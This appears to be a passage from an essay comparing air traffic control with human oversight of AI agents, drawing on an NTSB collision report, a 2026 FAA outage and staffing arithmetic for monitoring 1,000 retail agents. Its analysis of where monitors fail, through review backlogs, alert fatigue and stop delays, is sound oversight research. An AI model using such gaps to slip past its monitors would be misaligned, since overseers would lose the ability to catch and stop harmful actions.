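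A controller can also tell roughly where an airliner will be in a few minutes, because airliners climb and turn within known limits. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws on a basic result of control theory, that controlling a system requires knowing how it behaves and getting enough feedback from it. AI systems often do not meet these conditions. When a language model rewrites part of a large program, even the program's developers often do not know what the change will do. They can test the new code, but they learn little by watching the model write it.

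Air traffic controllers have also had more time to learn their system than AI overseers have. Leveson and colleagues wrote in 2009 that air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years because attempts to introduce new technology had failed. This hurt capacity but let controllers learn the system thoroughly. AI developers replace their models so often that overseers may still be learning how one model fails when the next arrives. A change in how a model is used can matter as much as a change of model. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that is safe only if a passenger can take the wheel when its sensors fail, but that someone then uses to transport children.

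The controller's last advantage is that lost separation gives a measurable warning before any harm occurs. Some automated systems have similar warnings. A medical infusion pump has a permitted range of doses, and the retailer can count refunds without a warehouse record. But nobody can measure how close a chatbot's medical advice came to hurting someone. Sometimes the feedback conceals the error. Predictive policing software can send officers to districts with many recorded crimes, where they record more, so the forecast appears correct. A measurable warning is the easiest of the controller's advantages to reproduce for AI, but only in tasks where there is something to measure.

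### Oversight and control

Laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight, but Manheim and Homewood complain that people use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. They define control as operational and technical measures that prevent failures, taken before or while a system runs. Oversight mostly means reviewing what has already happened or setting policy from above. It serves to detect failures, repair damage and give managers a reason to prevent further failures. People can also oversee a system as it runs, but they can prevent a failure only if they can trigger some form of control.

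By these definitions, controllers do much more than oversee. Manheim and Homewood quote a definition of control from research on company boards: "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". A controller has all of these powers. Pilots must follow a controller's instructions except in an emergency, and a pilot under positive control needs clearance before changing altitude, which prevents most conflicts. Oversight in the narrow sense is the job of the people who investigate a loss of separation afterwards.

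A retail employee who watches 50 AI agents and can switch them off has only part of an air traffic controller's authority. The agents choose their next step and take it without asking. A controller in the same position would watch pilots pick their own routes and would intervene when two aircraft got close. To match a controller's authority, the retailer would have to make its agents request clearance for every important step, such as a refund above a certain sum. That would slow the agents down, and approval could become a formality, with the agent in effect making the decision. For some systems, approving each step is impossible. Nobody can approve each movement of a car's fuel injector, for example, so engineers set its limits in advance.

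Gaube and colleagues count halting or overriding an output as oversight, so their real-time layer includes a good deal of control. Under a narrower definition, a company could claim to have human oversight by reading the logs once a month.

### Borrowing in part

Defenders of the model can accept most of these objections and still borrow parts of air traffic control. Leveson and colleagues describe a precedent for a narrow aim, the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which focuses on preventing flooding in submarines and recovering from it. The Navy has had other losses, but none from hull failure in the programme's 45 years. Leveson and colleagues doubt the programme would work elsewhere without big changes, but its narrow aim could still suit AI. The retailer, for example, might guard payments as strictly as the Navy guards hulls and worry less about the tone of its agents' replies.

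Which parts of the air traffic control model still apply to AI depends on what each part requires. Manheim and Homewood want anyone who deploys AI to write down, for each method of supervision, the risk it addresses, the conditions it needs and the ways it can fail. An acknowledged handoff needs only a person who accepts the case and a record of who accepted it. Flow control needs work that can wait, and a limit like the minimum separation between aircraft needs a quantity to measure. Splitting agents into groups that cannot affect one another requires control over their connections, but no knowledge of how the models work internally. Leveson and colleagues rank this kind of decoupling among the most effective and usually the cheapest ways to make a system safe, and redundancy among the least effective and most costly.

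Extra checks are still worth having if they fail in different ways, which is a reason to combine people, fixed rules and unrelated models. An emergency stop works where stopping is safe. The hardest practice to apply to AI oversight is leaving decisions to whoever is closest to the work. Someone watching 50 agents deserves the trust that colleagues give a radar controller only if that person can see what the agents are doing about as well as the controller can see the aircraft.

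## Evidence on the points in dispute

### A collision near Washington

La Porte and Consolini listed ample resources among the conditions for high reliability. Traffic had strained the control tower at Washington's Reagan National Airport for years when an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River on the evening of 29 January 2025, killing all 67 people aboard.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a year later. According to the report, the helicopter was flying south on Route 4, a charted helicopter route close to the approach path of runway 33. The jet had been heading for the main runway, but the controller asked its pilots to circle to runway 33, which made room for departures. The controller then told the helicopter crew about the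 jet. Their instructor pilot replied that they had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which the controller approved. Under visual separation, pilots who can see another aircraft take over responsibility for staying clear of it.

The helicopter crew had probably not picked out the right aircraft. The jet was still 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five airplanes approaching in the dark, and radio interference had cut the word "circling" from the controller's message. About 20 seconds before impact, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed the transmit switch at that moment and blocked the instruction.

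One controller was handling both the airplanes and the helicopters. The tower's procedures said that a second controller should normally take the helicopters until 9:30 on weekday evenings, but the two positions had been combined since 3:40 that afternoon. They were not combined for lack of staff. Three qualified controllers were on a break at the time, and the NTSB concluded that the supervisor had enough people to separate the positions, although the tower was slightly short-staffed, with 25 of its 28 controllers available for duty. Some controllers preferred to combine the positions in light traffic, because one person could then follow all the traffic without having to coordinate with a colleague.

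Traffic later increased. About 13 minutes before the collision, the controller had ten aircraft on the frequency and was starting to feel "a little overwhelmed". The controller considered asking for a second person but decided against it when a helicopter left the area. Ninety seconds before the collision, there were 12 aircraft, five of them helicopters. An assistant controller, whose main job was to watch for conflicts, was writing down what the helicopters were doing. The supervisor was listening to the radio on a speaker and later recalled that the tower was working only "one helicopter at a time".

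La Porte and Consolini watched a morning rush in which help arrived before anyone asked for it. The Washington tower had an assistant, a supervisor and spare controllers, but no rule required anyone to call in another person when traffic reached a set number of aircraft. Someone had to notice the overload first, and the most overloaded controller had the least time to report it.

The 1980s safety record covers only collisions between two aircraft under positive radar control. This collision probably falls outside it, because the aircraft were under visual separation, which left the helicopter's pilots responsible for staying clear of the jet. But leaving it out of any judgment of air traffic control would be too generous, because the controller had approved that arrangement, could see both aircraft on radar, and was in radio contact with both crews. Without visual separation, the rules would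 have required the aircraft to be 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically.

Visual separation has no minimum distance. A former manager told investigators that the tower relied on pilots to apply visual separation "99% of the time" when helicopters and airplanes mixed. The tower could therefore fit in more traffic without breaking a separation rule.

### The warnings before it

After the accident, analysts examined 944,179 airline take-offs and landings at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. They found 15,214 events in which an airplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Many of the 15,214 events were probably within the rules, since the count includes aircraft using visual separation.

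Airliners carry equipment that orders the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. It withholds these orders from a descending aircraft below 900 feet, where they would often be false alarms, and the collision happened at 278 feet. The rate of these orders is a common safety measure, and it was lower near Reagan than nationwide (13.9 against 21.7 per 10,000 flights), but it doesn't capture the danger to descending aircraft at that height.

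The tower's controllers had seen the danger. After a near miss in the same area in 2013, they formed a working group with helicopter operators and proposed moving or closing that stretch of Route 4. Members recalled getting no explanation of why the FAA did neither. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused because it used the term "hotspots" only for places on the ground. An automated system produced 874 reports of possible risk around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers, who looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule, classified none of them as a near midair collision.

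In 2023 the regional facility that guides aircraft towards the airport asked to cut arrivals on the main runway from 36 to 32 an hour in good weather. A tower manager said superiors had called the request "too political". The FAA reduced the rate to 30 after the accident. Three airports with similar runway layouts accepted between 24 and 28 arrivals an hour.

Perrow criticized accident research because investigators can nearly always find warnings once they know where to look. That criticism is weaker here because the controllers made their proposals years before the collision.

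Limited resources had a more gradual effect than an unstaffed position in the tower would. The regional facility had owned software for spacing arrivals by time for at least ten years and had trained its controllers to use it, but never switched it on. In February 2025 the project was on hold for lack of money. In 2018 the FAA had moved the tower to a lower pay grade, and experienced controllers left for better-paid posts. The two facilities had agreed that aircraft would reach the runway four miles apart, but about 40% arrived closer together. Controllers compensated by sending some jets to runway 33, and one manager described the attitude as "make it work".

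The NTSB connected this to the "normalization of deviance", a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined after the Challenger space shuttle disaster. People depart slightly from a standard, nothing goes wrong, and the departure becomes the new standard. The controllers' skill hid the shortage from managers who might have fixed it.

### When the service stopped

In November 2026 the FAA chose to lose capacity instead. According to the agency's *Nationwide Ground Stop*, a technical problem began at about 3:30 p.m. on 13 November and led it to halt departures across the country "out of an abundance of caution". *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) calls the incident a "communications meltdown". Sources told CBS News that an update to the network linking the control system had caused a reboot and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground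 stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026).

The FAA lifted the stop in under five hours, but airlines took much longer to recover. Lin (2026), in *'Walkie-talkie and paper just doesn’t cut it anymore'*, counted nearly 18,000 cancellations.

Flights seem to have remained safe, though the evidence is thin. Bot Mutiny's *The FAA Grounded Every US Flight Days After Expanding an AI Tool* (2026), a blog post that summarizes Reuters and other outlets, reports Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy's statement that more than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began and that radar and communications never failed completely. If Duffy was right, controllers could still see and speak to those aircraft. A count of lost separations during those hours would be much better evidence than his statement.

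The outage resembles a common-cause failure, because one network fault disrupted radar and communications data together. Flow control reduced the controllers' load during the outage because aircraft continued to land and no new ones took off.

### Cost pressure in Europe

In *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World*, Prowle, Biedermann and colleagues (2024) looked for the five principles at two air traffic services, Germany's Deutsche Flugsicherung and the smaller British company Air Navigation Solutions. They interviewed 17 people in 2018 and 2019 and analysed 672 documents, mostly operating instructions.

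Most interviewees thought cost had become more important since 2012, when the European Union began setting performance targets that covered cost-efficiency as well as safety. Several also said safety still came first. The researchers found no sign in the safety records that the targets had done harm.

This is mild evidence that reliability can survive budget pressure. However, the study interviewed managers but included no working controllers, who would be the first to notice a shrinking safety margin. The document analysis relied partly on counting words. "Safety" appeared 13,849 times, or about 20 times per document, which is roughly the frequency to expect in air traffic control instructions. The Washington tower's procedures were also full of safety duties. And a safety record can stay clean for years while the margin shrinks, as happened over the Potomac.

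### Can other organizations learn it?

Prowle and colleagues found that the five principles were well established in operations but not in support departments such as finance and human resources. Their interviewees did not think finance needed to follow the principles in detail, so the difference may be sensible. Still, people who work for a highly reliable organization apparently do not all pick up the same habits.

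Aviation regulators have tried to spread good habits through safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding hazards, reducing risks and checking that the remedies work. These systems overlap with the five principles but are not identical to them. The NTSB discusses them alongside James Reason's account of a good safety culture, in which people report hazards without fear and authority can shift when risk rises. Such shifts in authority resemble the operating modes that La Porte and Consolini described in control rooms.

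The Washington collision involved three organizations that had got to different stages with such a system, and none of them dealt with the danger.

The Army had barely started to adopt a safety management system. It ordered its units to do so in August 2024 and gave them until the end of 2030. Until shortly before the accident, the helicopter brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, who could spend only half their time on flight safety. The brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports of any kind in the previous year. Fear does not seem to be the reason, since they told investigators they felt free to raise concerns. Radar data later showed that 260 of 523 helicopter flights through the stretch of Route 4 where the aircraft collided had exceeded the altitude limit at some point. The Army did not know this because it had no programme for collecting such data from its helicopters.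 Defense Department policy required one, but nobody had funded it.

PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, had run an approved system since 2015 and regularly reviewed its pilots' reports. But it had no access to the FAA's measurements of how close aircraft had come to one another, and it did not identify an unusual risk of collision with helicopters.

The FAA's air traffic branch failed to act even though it had a well-documented system, the measurements, and about 40 safety reports about the airport each year from its own staff. Some employees feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist would speak to investigators only after retiring.

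The effects of training also faded. The FAA said it had taught controllers in 2017 to look for threats and errors before they led to accidents, but none of the controllers involved in the collision knew the term for this training or the ideas behind it.

In a more hopeful case, a helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning through the investigation that its aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in airliners. It had not known earlier because a helicopter without the warning equipment gets no alert, and the FAA had no established process for telling the other party.

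These cases suggest that organizations can adopt the forms of a safety programme quite easily, but that it does little unless staff have time for it, can see the relevant data and can get a decision from someone with power. The cases are weak evidence of how well such programmes work on average, because accident reports cover organizations that failed and can't show how many collisions similar systems have prevented elsewhere.

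### Can overseers see and act in time?

Suppose the online retailer expands to 1,000 AI agents, each taking two actions a minute. Monitoring software flags 1% of the actions, and a person needs two minutes to review each flag.

- 1,000 agents × 2 actions × 1% = 20 flags a minute
- 20 flags × 2 minutes = 40 reviewers, constantly busy

Forty reviewers is the minimum, since it allows for no breaks and assumes that flags arrive at a steady rate. If a fault raised the rate to 1.5% for ten minutes, 30 flags would arrive each minute while the reviewers dealt with 20, leaving a backlog of 100. When the rate fell back to 1%, the reviewers would keep pace with new flags but never clear the backlog. With 50 reviewers, the backlog would reach 50 and clear ten minutes after the rate fell. The retailer therefore needs spare people for the same reason a control centre does.

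Now suppose that one action in 10,000 would do serious harm, and that the software flags 90% of those. The reviewers would get 1,200 flags an hour, about 11 of them for harmful actions. Each reviewer would see a harmful action roughly every four hours, after about 110 false alarms. About one harmful action an hour would go unflagged.

It is hard to stay alert for events that rare. The NTSB cites a 1989 experiment by Thackray and Touchstone in a simulated control room, where people who had been on task for more than 90 minutes took longer to notice complex problems such as two aircraft on the same path at the same altitude. The Washington supervisor had been in position for nearly two and a half hours, and investigators thought reduced alertness was likely. Under a union agreement, controllers should not work more than two hours without a break, but the agreement does not cover supervisors.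 The retailer's reviewers might do somewhat better than people watching a screen, because they have to make a decision about each flag, but they would have good reason to expect the next flag to be false.

Experts can be slow to notice problems even when they are busy. In a 2021 study by Crutchfield and colleagues, which the NTSB cites, experienced tower controllers' average time to detect an abnormal event ranged from 14 to 204 seconds, depending on the event.

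People can also notice a danger and respond to it wrongly. At the Washington tower, an automatic conflict alert sounded about 20 seconds before the collision, and the controller was speaking to the helicopter crew within two seconds. But the controller asked whether the crew could see the jet. The rules called for a safety alert to both crews, with an instruction such as to climb or turn. Investigators noted that asking the question took less thought than issuing the alert, which matters to someone already handling a dozen aircraft. People who oversee AI would probably need to rehearse the exact command for stopping an agent, so that the right response is also the easiest one under pressure.

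Better alerts would have given the jet's pilots more time. They heard only "Traffic, traffic," about 20 seconds before impact. In a simulation, a system that announced the other aircraft's direction and distance gave its first warning 59 seconds before impact. In another simulation, investigators let a newer collision-avoidance system issue instructions at altitudes as low as 300 feet, and the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%.

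The designers of the older equipment had accepted some missed dangers in exchange for fewer false alarms. The retailer faces the same choice when it sets its flag rate. If it flagged 0.5% of actions instead of 1%, it could manage with 20 reviewers, but more harmful actions would probably go unseen.

AI companies have made more progress on stopping systems than on knowing when to stop them. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The retailer's 1,000 agents would take nearly 1,200 more actions in that time. The 35 seconds also exclude the time before somebody gives the order. If a reviewer were as slow to notice the fault as the controllers were with the hardest events in the 2021 study, the agents would take almost 8,000 actions before they stopped.

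Automatic monitors could shorten that delay. Anthropic already runs some that build on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text. But Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the company's interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
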